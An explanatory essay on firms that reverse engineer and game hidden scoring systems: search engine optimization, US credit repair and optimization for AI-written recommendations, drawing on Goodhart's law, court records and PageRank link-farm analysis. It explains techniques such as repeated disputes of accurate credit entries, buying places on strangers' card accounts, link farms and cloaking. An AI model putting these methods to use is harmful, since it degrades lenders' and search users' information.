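# Intermediary industries that reverse engineer and game opaque AI systems

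## Why firms form around hidden scoring systems

Automated scoring systems now make or shape many decisions about people and businesses. They rank web pages, rate borrowers, sort job applicants and pick the companies that an AI assistant recommends. The operator, the organization that builds or runs such a system, rarely publishes the rules. The scored party, the person or firm whose outcome depends on the system, often stands to gain or lose money. An intermediary is a business that studies how the scoring system behaves and charges scored parties for a better outcome. Search engine optimization (SEO), the work of making web pages rank higher in search results, has been a trade since the 1990s. Credit repair in the United States goes back to the 1970s. Firms that sell places in AI-written answers, a service called generative engine optimization (GEO), are only a few years old.

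In search, the operator is usually Google, the scored party might be a furniture shop with a website, and the intermediary is an SEO agency. Google's *Do you need an SEO?*, an advice page for such shops, lists what agencies sell: reviews of a site's content and structure, technical advice, keyword research, training, and optimization for generative AI. In credit, lenders consult a car loan applicant's FICO score, which is calculated from credit records by a method the company FICO designed. A credit repair firm offers to raise that score, chiefly by disputing entries in the records. In AI recommendations, the operator might be OpenAI, the scored party a plumber, and the intermediary a marketing agency like GOJI. Dynamic Business' *How to get your business recommended by ChatGPT and AI search*, written by GOJI in October 2026, describes a customer who once typed "plumber Brunswick" into Google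 and now asks ChatGPT whom to call, and ChatGPT names a few businesses.

### Why the rules stay hidden, and how they get out

Operators mostly defend secrecy as a protection against cheating. Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) offered site owners questions to ask about their own pages but withheld the actual ranking signals so that people could not game the results. Google's *detecting spam* traces this caution to the founders' 1999 paper on PageRank, the part of the algorithm that treats links to a page as evidence of its worth. Spammers responded to the paper by paying each other for links. Credit-score companies and insurers make a similar case, as the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019) recount in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*. The US tax agency goes further by concealing both the formula that picks returns for audit and the score that each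 return receives.

The argument for secrecy is stronger when people can easily fake what the system measures. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) cite the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who grant that a search optimizer could build a farm of linked sites if the signals became public, but point out that the signals in a credit file are much harder to fabricate. Secrecy also suits operators for reasons unrelated to cheating. Cofone and Strandburg treat the operator as an agent of the public whose interests only partly match the public's, and argue that talk of gaming can shield bias, inefficiency or shirking in the design from scrutiny. Google's account of link buying describes a real instance of gaming, but it is also an operator's justification for keeping its system secret.

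Operators can't hide the outcomes of their scoring systems, because those outcomes are the product they offer. Anyone can change one feature of a page, wait, and see whether its ranking changes. Someone who does this with a thousand pages can start to separate the features that matter from those that don't. This is called probing, which means submitting many inputs to a hidden system and inferring its rules from the outputs. Even casual users do a little of it. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, mention users of the dating app Tinder who, without having seen the code, come to think that a pet in their photos improves how the app treats their profile.

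Probing yields an estimate, and operators can make it less accurate. Google's guidance on outside SEO tools warns that these tools have no access to its internal ranking data, so their predictions are their own. Google's spam policies ban automated queries, including those that only check rankings. *Check Your Nov. 18 Rank Data Before Blaming The Core Update* (Southern, 2026) describes how blocking affected a rank tracker, a service that records where pages stand in the results. For some hours during a broad ranking update in November 2026, the tracker received about a tenth of its usual Google data, and one of the blocks was a sign-in page. An agency reading that day's figures could easily have mistaken missing data for the effect of the update.

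Leaked documents can also reveal scoring rules. iPullRank's *Secrets from the Algorithm*, an SEO agency's analysis of leaked Google engineering documentation, counts 14,014 attributes in 2,596 modules. One attribute scores the effort in user discussions on a page. An outsider can learn from such an entry that Google has a place to store the score, but would have to probe further to find out how much it counts, if at all.

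### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Gaming is possible because scoring systems rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the operator cares about. A lender cannot yet know whether an applicant will repay, so it looks at past payments. A search engine estimates a page's usefulness partly from links. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish three layers of proxies. The recorded data stand in for the person's actual features, and may contain a typing error. The system's prediction stands in for the true outcome. The outcome that the designers chose to predict stands in for the one they ideally want. Scored parties can seldom affect the second and third layers, so they work on the first by changing what the system records about them.

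Optimizing for a proxy can help or harm, depending on the starting point. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, x and y, whose sum is the true value. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. The best feasible point has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy measures only x, maximizing it drives x up to about 4.25 and y down to zero, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for anyone who started with both features at 3, for a total of 6, but a slight gain for anyone who started with both at 2, for a total of 4. If x is how well a page covers the words people search for and y is how accurate it is, the example fits a familiar pattern in which optimizing for the proxy helps a neglected site and damages a good one.

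This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms. The regressional variant is purely statistical and affects every imperfect metric. If a metric equals the goal plus random noise, selecting the cases with the highest scores also selects cases where noise raised the score. If the goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a page that scores four points above average on the metric will, on average, be only two points above average on the goal.

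In the extremal variant, selection reaches extreme values where the old relationship between the measure and its target no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads low in gales beyond its design limits. In the causal variant, the operator's intervention breaks that relationship. A teacher who drills pupils in test-taking weakens the correlation between their scores on two tests, and a teacher who alters the marks makes those marks useless as a measure of learning.

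The fourth variant, the adversarial one, requires other people. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two main forms. They associate the first with Campbell's law, which holds that the more weight decisions place on an indicator, the more corruption it attracts. The operator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the operator's goal and X is everything else that moves the metric. An outsider with a different goal, G_A, knows the metric and selects for G_A · X, favoring cases where G_A and X are both high. Across all cases, G_A may have no correlation with what the outsider selects for. But the operator then picks the cases with the highest M_R, many of which have a high X, and in that group the correlation turns positive. In search, for example, a seller builds links to the pages that earn the most, and an engine that ranks by links puts those pages at the top.

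The second form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In this form, the operator's reward changes what outsiders want by adding the operator's metric to their existing goal. They then look for a cause of the metric that was constant or invisible when the operator first studied it, and change it. Paying for links fits this description well. A high ranking brings customers, so it works as a bounty even if the search engine doesn't intend it as one.

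Better statistics help with the first two variants, and more careful causal reasoning helps with the third. They help less with the fourth, because links may have been a sound sign of usefulness in the data until people learned that links were rewarded. Both adversarial forms need someone who can work out what moves the metric, which a single shop owner can rarely do. An intermediary sells that knowledge to many shops at once.

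The damage from optimizing a proxy varies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes a weak case, in which the proxy and the goal stop correlating as optimization proceeds, from a strong case, in which the goal falls to its minimum. It treats the correlation as only a first check. For a search engine that ranks pages by links, the weak case means that links no longer indicate which pages are good, and the strong case means that the ranking selects the worst pages.

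### Gaming and real improvement

Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. For example, a shop games its search ranking by buying links, but not by rewriting confusing product pages, because clearer pages help customers. Much of what intermediaries sell falls between these two cases.

When a borrower's credit report shows a missed payment that never happened, a successful dispute raises the score without changing how likely the borrower is to repay. This is plainly not gaming, though it fits the literal definition, because the record now describes the borrower more accurately. Cofone and Strandburg offer a criterion that handles the case better, under which strategic behavior does social harm only when it makes the proxy less informative about the decision maker's underlying goals. Correcting an error makes the proxy more informative, but a firm may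 send much the same letter to dispute a true entry until it disappears, which makes the proxy less informative.

Making pages readable to crawlers raises a similar difficulty. A crawler is the program that fetches web pages for a search engine or an AI company, and it may fail to read text that a page assembles in the visitor's browser. Fixing this lets the crawler read the text without changing the page for human readers. Google recommends the work, and GOJI lists making a site readable to AI crawlers as the first of its five steps for businesses. The same technical skill can be used for cloaking, in which a site shows the crawler one page and visitors another. Google's policies give the example of showing a page about travel to the search engine and a page about discount drugs to people. The policies also forbid hiding white text on a white background, but they allow text that only a blind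 visitor's screen reader picks up.

Google therefore has to write much of its policy in terms of purpose. It accepts a paid link if the site tags it as sponsored, but treats it as spam if the buyer wants it for ranking. Purpose is hard to observe from outside, and a rule about purpose leaves the operator a good deal of discretion. Scholars also disagree about what counts as gaming. Sax and Wang include any strategic attempt to get a better outcome than the operator intended the system to give. Cofone and Strandburg don't count acting strategically to escape an unjustified refusal, even if the operator would have preferred the refusal to stand. Cofone and Strandburg's definition is better for judging an intermediary, because an operator's design can itself be at fault.

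### What it costs to know the rules

Google tells small local businesses that they can probably do much of their search optimization themselves, starting with a free guide. The guide doesn't cover what has to be learned by experiment, and a single client has few results to learn from. A borrower applies for only a handful of loans in a decade, and a shop sees only its own search rankings. An agency with 2,000 clients can compare 2,000 sets of rankings, and once it has worked out a rule, it can apply that rule just as easily for every client.

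The business pays when

clients × fee > initial learning cost + (rule changes × cost of relearning).

Suppose an intermediary has 2,000 clients who each pay $300 a year, giving it an income of $600,000. It spends $200,000 to learn how a scoring system behaves, and another $50,000 to update that knowledge each time the operator changes the rules. If the rules change eight times in the first year, the firm's costs also total $600,000 and it breaks even. With a ninth change, it loses $50,000. The table keeps these hypothetical costs the same and varies the number of clients.

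| Clients | Yearly income | Rule changes at break-even | Learning cost per client at eight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $300,000 | 2 | $600 |
| 2,000 | $600,000 | 8 | $300 |
| 4,000 | $1,200,000 | 20 | $150 |
| 10,000 | $3,000,000 | 56 | $60 |

Frequent changes therefore favor large intermediaries. At eight changes a year, the firm with 1,000 clients loses money on every client, while the firm with 10,000 could cut its fee by more than half and still profit. Established firms also have an advantage, because in its second year the 2,000-client firm no longer has to cover the initial $200,000 and can absorb twelve changes, while a new firm of the same size can absorb only eight. An operator that changes its rules often to defeat gaming may reduce the number of small agencies and leave the market to the firms best able to keep up. Blocking rank trackers also favors large firms, since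 it raises the cost of learning for everyone and large firms can spread that cost over more clients.

Eight changes a year is close to the number of updates that Google announces. Google's status dashboard lists eight ranking updates from August 2025 to August 2026, and Pi Datametrics' *Google Algorithm Updates* lists eight released in 2026 by late November, with another due in December. But Search Engine Journal's *Google Says They Launch Thousands Of Updates Every Year* quotes Google's John Mueller, who put the total for 2023 at over 4,700 launches out of more than 700,000 tests. Most of these presumably break nothing that an agency sells, and only those that do belong in the formula. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates* that Google has also begun to document when sites get advance notice of significant updates. Notice helps an agency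 decide when to measure, but the agency still has to relearn what works after the update.

The formula omits the work done for each client, which grows in total with the number of clients and gives large firms no such advantage. It also holds the fee and the number of clients fixed, although a rule change may send worried site owners to an agency for the first time. A small agency can pay only a fraction of the learning cost by renting data from a rank tracker or following the trade press. It can also sell real improvements, such as clearer product pages. These should remain effective after most rule changes, at least those that bring the proxy closer to the goal, so an agency that mainly writes clearer pages has little to relearn.

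Operators can enter this market themselves with almost nothing to learn about the system. FICO already sells consumers a premium service that explains how different data affect their scores, and Tinder announced, then abandoned, a paid coaching service for its own matching system. Sax and Wang call this gaming-the-system-as-a-service, and their main worry is that a company that sells insight into its own rules has a reason to keep those rules obscure. Such a company also determines how much work every competing intermediary must do to learn the rules.

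## Credit repair in the United States, 1970 to 2023

Credit repair firms have an easier start than search optimizers, who mostly have to guess at the rules they work on. The rule that matters most to credit repair firms is in a federal statute, which requires credit bureaus to delete any entry they cannot verify. The scoring formula is secret, but a firm can raise many scores without knowing it.

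### From credit report to credit score

Credit bureaus keep files on what people borrow and how they repay. In the mid-2000s the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each held records on as many as 1.5 billion accounts and about 210 million people, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Federal Reserve Board's *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* (2006). Lenders, debt collectors and other companies, known as furnishers, supply the data voluntarily, in about 4 billion updates a month. A full credit report lists the person's identifying details, each debt with its payment history, public records such as bankruptcies, debts in collection, and the companies that have asked to see the file.

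*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner 2010) describes how Federal Reserve staff imitated a commercial credit score using a national sample of about 300,000 TransUnion files. TransUnion first reduced each file to 312 summary measures, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of serious late payments. The staff then sorted people into three groups and fitted a separate equation to each. The "thin" group had two accounts or fewer. The "dirty" group had more accounts and a serious blemish, such as a payment 90 days late, a bankruptcy, or more than $50 in collection. Everyone else was "clean". Each equation used the measures that best separated borrowers who kept paying over the next 18 months from borrowers who fell at least 90 days behind. The final score is a percentile, so a quarter of people score 25 or less, and one point equals roughly five points on the FICO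 scale.

Every input to this kind of credit score comes from the consumer's credit file. An intermediary can therefore raise the score by getting bad entries removed or good entries added, and the American credit repair industry came to sell both services.

### The right to dispute an entry

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in October 1970. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the original law required a bureau to reinvestigate a disputed entry "within a reasonable period of time" and promptly delete anything inaccurate or no longer verifiable. The bureau could refuse to reinvestigate only if it had reasonable grounds to think the dispute frivolous or irrelevant, and contradictory information in the consumer's file was not enough by itself. In 1996 Congress set a deadline of 30 days, which a bureau can extend by up to 15 if the consumer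 sends more information during that period. The bureau must also notify whoever supplied the information within five business days, and it cannot charge the consumer for the reinvestigation.

The burden of proof falls on whoever reported the debt. This makes sense when a person never opened the account, since she can hardly prove that she didn't, while the lender should have records. But under the same rule, a credit bureau also deletes a true entry if the lender has lost the paperwork or doesn't answer. TransUnion told the FTC and Federal Reserve Board that its system automatically deleted a disputed entry after 28 days without a reply.

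Furnishers missed the deadline to reply in 6% of the disputes that passed through the industry's electronic system in the first five months of 2004, and the bureaus deleted those entries. In the other cases, furnishers had the entry modified (54%), confirmed it (22%) or asked for its deletion (18%). The bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association, gave these figures to the two agencies. It said it couldn't determine whether the entries deleted after a missed deadline were accurate.

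### Disputing in bulk

Firms that sold consumers help in using their right to dispute credit report entries became known as credit clinics. A clinic disputed the negative entries on a client's report whether or not they were true, then disputed any that remained again. The client's score might go up if the furnisher, the company that had reported the entry, failed to confirm it, and the client was no worse off if the furnisher did confirm it.

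If each round of disputes has a 10% chance of removing an accurate entry, independent of the other rounds, then six rounds have a 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%, chance of removing it. A client who disputed ten such entries by letter every month could expect to have four or five of them removed in half a year.

The 0.1 is an assumption, but data from July 2004 make it look reasonable. By the end of that month, furnishers that used the electronic system had answered 94% of the disputes they received from one bureau, and furnishers that still used paper had answered 82%. The table treats each unanswered dispute as a deletion.

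| Chance of removal per round | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (electronic furnishers) | 17% | 31% | 52% |
| 10% (assumed) | 27% | 47% | 72% |
| 18% (paper furnishers) | 45% | 70% | 91% |

These figures probably overstate what repetition achieves. Rounds are not really independent, because a bank that confirms an entry in March still has the records in April. Much of the gain would come early, from furnishers that never respond to disputes. Bureaus can also refuse repeats. TransUnion identified about 5% of its disputes as repeats with nothing new, and said it might treat them as frivolous without contacting the furnisher. Deleted entries also sometimes return, because a furnisher can have one restored by certifying that it is complete and accurate. In a 2004 survey by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, 13% of consumers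 whose disputed information had disappeared said it later came back. Still, a few weeks without the entry may be enough for someone about to apply for a mortgage.

The bureaus also tried secrecy. Their staff summarize each dispute with one or two of 26 codes, such as "Not his/hers", before sending it to the furnisher. The trade association showed the agencies the full list but would not let them publish it, arguing that credit repair firms would use the codes to remove accurate information.

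The share of disputes that come from credit repair firms is unknown. F&I and Showroom, a car-finance magazine, reported from a federal study that consumers contacted the credit bureaus about eight million times in 2011 to dispute between 32 and 38 million items. That average of four or more items per contact could reflect bulk disputing, but it could also reflect individual consumers whose files contained many errors. A 2021 federal report did not separate out disputes submitted by credit repair firms. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' group, complained about this in *CFPB Reports on Credit Disputes* (2021) and asked for a count of those disputes and of how many were valid.

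### The 1996 Act and the firms that adapted to it

Congress regulated credit repair through the Credit Repair Organizations Act, passed on September 30, 1996, as part of the same omnibus law that set the 30-day deadline. The Act forbids anyone to make untrue or misleading statements to a bureau or lender about a consumer's creditworthiness, and forbids firms to mislead clients about their services. Firms may not take payment for a service until they have fully performed it. They must give clients a written contract, three business days to cancel, and a notice explaining that consumers can dispute errors themselves and that nobody has a right to have accurate, current and verifiable information removed. A bureau must still remove an accurate entry if the furnisher fails to verify it.

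Firms that sold by telephone already faced a stricter rule. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule of August 1995 forbids them to request or accept any fee until the period they promised for the work has ended and they have shown the client a credit report proving the results. A bureau must have issued that report more than six months after the results were achieved. Deleted entries can come back, so the wait shows whether the improvement has lasted. It also means that a firm works for more than half a year before it is paid.

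The biggest firms found a way to charge monthly. The brands Lexington Law and CreditRepair.com both depended on Progrexion, a group of companies in Utah. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2023) describes how they operated. The brands billed at the end of each month for work already done, which is at least arguably consistent with the 1996 Act if each month's letters count as a complete service. The contract ran to more than twenty pages and stated that the client was paying for efforts, not for any particular result. They advertised that they challenged "questionable" items. A letter that questions an entry is less likely to contain a false statement than one that calls the entry wrong, though the court did not rule on that point.

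Little of the work required expertise. A telephone agent went through the client's credit report and asked some questions, and software owned by Progrexion assembled a letter from a stock of examples. The letter went out in the client's name, which may have made it harder for a bureau or lender to recognize as a credit repair company's work. No lawyer reviewed it, even at Lexington Law, where clients had formally hired a law firm. The software then sent more letters every month. The companies first suggested that sending a small number each month worked better, but conceded in court that the number depended on the price of the client's plan. When the judge asked why a client with twelve promising items wouldn't have all twelve challenged in the first letter, the companies' lawyer replied that the client had probably not paid for twelve.

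According to the same order, in 2021 Lexington Law paid $135 million to Progrexion for marketing, $85 million for telemarketing, $128 million to license software and $41 million for billing and office work. These payments came to 82.7% of its revenue, and more than half of the money went to finding and signing up clients. Intermediaries would have met the break-even condition easily if learning had been their only cost, since the key rule had hardly changed in decades, but each new client was expensive to win.

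### The case against Lexington Law and CreditRepair.com

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued both brands and their parent companies on May 2, 2019. The CFPB's *Amended Complaint* (2022) alleges that they charged a first fee, typically $99.95, and then $79.95 to $129.95 a month until the client canceled. Six monthly fees alone would total about $480 to $780.

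Much of the complaint concerns how the companies found customers. Progrexion paid marketing partners that advertised mortgages, car loans or rent-to-own homes, and took over the call when a caller had bad credit. One of its most productive partners guaranteed anyone a home loan with a down payment of at most 3.5%, regardless of credit, but according to the CFPB it made no loans. Progrexion told partners to check that callers had negative entries on their credit reports and a working payment card, and to present these checks as requirements for the loan or house. Some partners used SEO to bring people to their websites, so one intermediary industry helped supply customers to another.

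On March 10, 2023, the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah ruled on the billing claim alone. The companies admitted that they charged monthly without waiting six months or providing the required report, but argued that the rule did not apply to them because they promised no results. The court noted that their own advertising contradicted this, citing, among other evidence, a script with the claim that clients saw an average of ten negative items removed within the first few months. It added that the rule would apply even if they had promised no results, because it has no exception for such sellers.

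The companies filed for bankruptcy in June 2023. They said that they had closed about 80% of the business, including the call centers, and laid off about 900 people in response to the ruling, as the CFPB reported when it announced a settlement that August. Their combined revenue in 2022 had been about $388 million. The regulator's case page, the CFPB's *Progrexion Marketing, Inc.; PGX Holdings, Inc.; Progrexion Teleservices, Inc.; eFolks, LLC*, gives the terms that the court approved on August 30:

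- a judgment of $2,660,926,481 for consumer redress against all the defendants
- civil penalties of $45,817,452 against Progrexion and $18,408,726 against Lexington Law
- a ten-year ban on telemarketing credit repair
- notices telling remaining clients who had signed up by phone that they could cancel

In December 2024 the CFPB announced it was sending $1.8 billion to 4.3 million people, an average of about $420 each. The money came from a fund made up entirely of civil penalties. The two penalties in this case totaled about $64 million, so other lawbreakers must have paid for nearly all of the refunds.

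The outcome of the largest case ever brought against credit repair depended on when a firm may bill its customers. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2023), the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the deception claims never reached a verdict. The court also did not decide whether the letters had challenged accurate entries or whether they worked.

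### Paying for a place on a stranger's account

The second technique adds good entries to a credit report. It grew out of a rule meant to help married women. In the 1970s, women complained that lenders reported joint accounts only in the husband's name, which left wives without a credit history of their own. The Federal Reserve responded in 1975 with Regulation B. If a spouse is an "authorized user", someone who may use an account without owing the debt, lenders that report to the bureaus must report the account for that spouse too and consider it when she applies for credit.

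In practice, lenders report all authorized users and don't indicate which are spouses. The account's whole history then appears in the user's file, so a person added today to a card with a spotless record since 1987 acquires that entire record. Scores such as FICO's traditionally gave these accounts the same weight as the person's own.

Avery and colleagues recount that in 2007 companies began charging people $1,000 to $2,000 to have their names added to a stranger's credit card account. Each company found cardholders with good accounts, who earned about $200 a month for adding a buyer's name. The buyer didn't receive a card or the account number and so couldn't spend anything, but a buyer who got a card directly from the lender could legally have run up charges.

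To find out how much such a purchase could achieve, the three economists added one imaginary authorized-user account to each of the 232,467 files in the 2003 sample that contained enough information to score, then recomputed every score. The added account dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. Its age and limit were better than those of about 90% of accounts, so the results are close to the most a buyer could hope for. "Subprime" in the table means the lowest band of scores, below near-prime and prime.

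| Group | Average score before | Average gain | Share of subprime borrowers who left that band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 28% |
| Oldest account under two years | 37.9 | 22.4 | 43% |
| Two accounts or fewer | 44.6 | 19.4 | 50% |
| Two or more late payments in two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 8% |

A gain of 22.4 points is equivalent to roughly 110 points on the FICO scale. One added account could greatly raise the score of someone with a short record, but someone who had recently missed several payments would usually remain subprime. About 1% of people lost points, mostly because the extra account moved them from the thin group to the dirty one, where an existing blemish counted more heavily against them. To steer clients away from that outcome, a seller would need to know a good deal about how a scoring system was built.

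Such purchases count as gaming, since the buyer is no more likely to repay than before. The study could not measure how common they were, because a bought account looks the same in the data as one shared with a spouse or child. Fitch Ratings, a credit-rating agency, found authorized-user accounts in the files of borrowers with high FICO scores who had defaulted on mortgages.

FICO revised its model to give these accounts less weight. VantageScore, a rival score, excluded them, so removing them was technically possible. But Regulation B required lenders to consider a spouse's accounts, and the files did not show who was a spouse. Many people also used these accounts honestly. More than a third of people in the sample had at least one, including 54% of married women and 43% of married men.

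Authorized-user accounts also carried real information. Avery and colleagues rebuilt the model without them and compared how well the two versions separated good payers from bad, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the widest gap, in percentage points, between the shares of bad and good payers below any given score. Without the accounts, the statistic barely changed for the whole population, from 57.1 to 57.0, but fell from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with two accounts or fewer. Those in this group who had authorized-user accounts lost 5.2 points on average. The sample predates the companies that sold places on accounts, so it mostly reflects genuine family ties. The accounts were therefore most useful to lenders in judging the same people who could gain most by buying one. Giving them less weight makes a bought account less valuable, but it also discounts part of the honest record of a young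 wife or a student. FICO couldn't avoid that trade-off by itself, because only lenders knew anything about how an authorized user was related to the account holder, and they did not pass it on.

### The case for credit repair

Credit files contain many mistakes. In a 2012 FTC study that the CFPB cites, 26% of consumers identified at least one potentially important error in their reports. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, estimates that 6 million of the 30 million Californians with a credit report have errors in it, and that 1.5 million have errors serious enough to alter their lives. Because errors are so common, a firm that challenges every negative entry will also remove many false ones.

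Bureaus and furnishers have often investigated disputes poorly. Consumer groups told the FTC and Federal Reserve Board that bureaus merely "parrot" what the furnisher tells them and do not forward the letters and bills that people send as proof. TransUnion confirmed that it typically didn't forward such documents, though it said it would correct a file itself if it could authenticate them. Some furnishers reported that 30% to 40% of disputes reached them under a catch-all code such as "other". Bureaus said that some of the documents they receive are false because of credit repair. The many doubtful disputes give bureaus a reason to process all disputes quickly and by code, which makes it harder for a person with a real error and good evidence to get a proper hearing. Even honest clients then benefit from the persistence that credit repair firms sell.

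The evidence that clients benefited comes mostly from the firms. CreditRepair.com advertised an average of 11.6 removals in four months and a 40-point gain. Lexington Law's website claimed that 89% of past clients "who saw a credit score increase" gained an average of 40 points in six months, a figure that leaves out everyone whose score stayed flat or fell. Neither firm's figures come with a comparison group, and some negative entries would have dropped off anyway because of their age or after a letter from the client. In the Government Accountability Office's survey, 69% of people who had disputed something said the information was removed. These were consumers in general rather than credit repair clients, and anyone can file a dispute for free. Some clients surely got errors corrected that they would otherwise have left alone, but it is much less clear that the service was worth several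 hundred dollars.

### What the law changed and what it left alone

The 1996 Act and the telemarketing rule changed how firms deal with their clients. Firms have to put terms in writing, and since the 2023 ruling, those that sell by phone know they can't collect a monthly fee while they work. Progrexion stopped telemarketing. Its chief executive said in a press release carried by Silicon UK that he expected other firms to stop as well or to change how they billed. A firm that signs up clients entirely online doesn't face the six-month wait, but the 1996 Act still forbids it to charge before performing the service.

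Neither law changed the dispute process. Bureaus still delete an entry, accurate or not, if the furnisher misses the deadline to respond, and disputes are still free to send. Congress could not have made repeated disputes harder without also making them harder for people whose first dispute was carelessly investigated. Tens of millions of people now send disputes to the bureaus each year, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), and complaints to the CFPB about the bureaus have surged since 2023.

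## Search engine optimization and ranking changes, 1995 to 2024

Search companies can change their ranking rules overnight, without notice or explanation. They have done so many times since the mid-1990s, and after each large change the SEO industry has found another technique to sell. Credit repair, by contrast, depends on a rule that has been in federal law since 1970.

### Counting words

The first web search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them. A page that used "laptop" often was presumably about laptops, so the number of times a word appeared served as a proxy for relevance. Site owners could exploit this by loading their pages with search terms, a practice called keyword stuffing. By May 1996 the Boston Herald was reporting on sites that added hundreds of irrelevant words to their pages. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes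 a typical case in which a pornography site adds thousands of keywords in a color that hides them from visitors, and the engine then returns the site to people searching for something else.

Search engines could make repeating a word less effective. Okapi BM25, a formula from the 1990s that research engines still use, gives a word that appears f times on a page a weight of about 2.2f / (f + 1.2), ignoring page length. One appearance counts for 1, ten for 1.96, and a hundred for 2.17. The formula does little against a page with a thousand different words used once each, which is closer to what the pornography site did. Search engine operators also stopped relying on text that visitors never see. Google said in 2009 that its web ranking ignored the keywords tag, a list of topics in a page's code.

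### PageRank and the link farm

Links looked harder to fake than words, because other people had to make them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed PageRank at Stanford before they founded Google in 1998. It scores a page by the links that point to it and gives more weight to links from pages with high scores of their own. Imagine a surfer who, with probability d, follows a random link on the current page, and otherwise jumps to a random page among all N pages on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there:

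A page's PageRank is (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum, over every page that links to it, of the linking page's PageRank divided by its number of outgoing links).

The constant d, called the damping factor, is usually 0.85. A page with no incoming links receives only random jumps and scores 0.15/N.

Spammers soon made the links themselves. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, calculated how much a spammer can gain from a link farm, a group of pages that exist only to raise the score of one target page. In the best arrangement, all n farm pages link to the target and nowhere else, and the target links back to them. If T is the target's score and F the score of each farm page, then, ignoring links from outside the farm,

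F = (1 − d)/N + dT/n

T = (1 − d)/N + dnF.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

T = (1 + dn) / ((1 + d)N).

With 1,000 farm pages and d = 0.85, the target scores 851/(1.85N), or about 460/N, which is roughly 3,000 times the score of a page with no incoming links. Much of this comes from the target's links back to the farm. If the target linked to outside pages instead, it would score only about 128/N, because the surfer would leave the farm and seldom return. Each additional farm page adds about 0.46/N, so the gain depends on how many pages the spammer can afford to run.

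Spammers could do better still by cooperating. If two of them each own a 1,000-page farm, and each target links only to the other target instead of to its own farm, both targets score about 851/N, 85% more than either could get alone. Cooperation doesn't always benefit the largest member. In a ring of ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 pages each, the biggest farm's target scored less than it would have alone, so its owner had reason to leave or to charge the others. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that some alliances rest on a payment from a "client" to a "service provider", which is the business of an intermediary that sells links.

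TrustRank, which the two had proposed with Pedersen a year earlier, was designed to counter link farms of this kind. It uses almost the same calculation as PageRank, but the surfer's random jumps land only on sites that a person has checked. The method relies on the fact that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A farm scores zero, however many pages it has, if no trusted site links to it directly or through a chain of links.

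Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They examined 1,250 candidate sites by hand and kept 178 as trusted seeds. Then they ranked all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score, so the top group had only 86 sites. Almost 20% of the sites they sampled from the second group were spam. When they regrouped the sites by TrustRank, the top five groups had almost no spam.

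TrustRank worked less well further down the ranking. A cutoff after the tenth group would have excluded 45% of the good sites in the sample, and 14% of the sites above it would still have been spam. More than a third of all sites had no incoming links and so received no trust, whatever their quality. The seed sites also had to belong to an identifiable institution or company, which favors sites that such organizations already link to.

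Another detection method compares a page's ordinary PageRank with the PageRank it would keep if random jumps landed only on known good pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that about 95% of the 25,000 sites it flagged were targets of very large link farms, which leaves perhaps 1,250 that were not. The method also misses targets that get most of their PageRank from links outside the farm, so spammers had good reason to buy links on real sites rather than build more pages.

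### How practitioners learned the rules

SEO practitioners had five main ways to find out what raised a page's ranking in a search engine. The most convincing was an experiment on test sites. For example, a practitioner might make ten pairs of near-identical pages about an invented word, change one feature on one page of each pair, and see which page ranks higher. If the feature has no effect, the changed page will rank higher in nine or more of the ten pairs only about 1% of the time. A well-run test can show that a feature raises the ranking of pages with no history and no competitors, but the same feature may make very little difference when a page competes with the site of a shop that has gathered links for ten years.

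An agency that tracks rankings for many clients can see when a change happened and which sites it affected. If 40 of 200 clients fall on the same day, the agency can look for what the 40 have in common. Often they share several traits: sites that bought links may also have thin pages, and the agency may have recommended both.

Correlation studies collect thousands of search results and look for features associated with high positions. They can make a weak pattern look decisive. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of −0.98 between a result's position and the length of its main text, with pages nearer the top longer on average. But length and the other features measured could not predict where a given page would rank.

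The reason is that they averaged over thousands of pages at each of 20 positions. Suppose that each step up the ranking adds 0.2 links to the average page, while pages at the same position vary with a standard deviation of 8 links. Position then explains only about 2% of the variation among pages. If a researcher first averages 7,000 pages at each position, the correlation across the 20 averages is above 0.99. A client who saw only that correlation might pay a lot for a feature that hardly matters. Causation can also run the other way, since people are more likely to link to pages they find at the top of the results.

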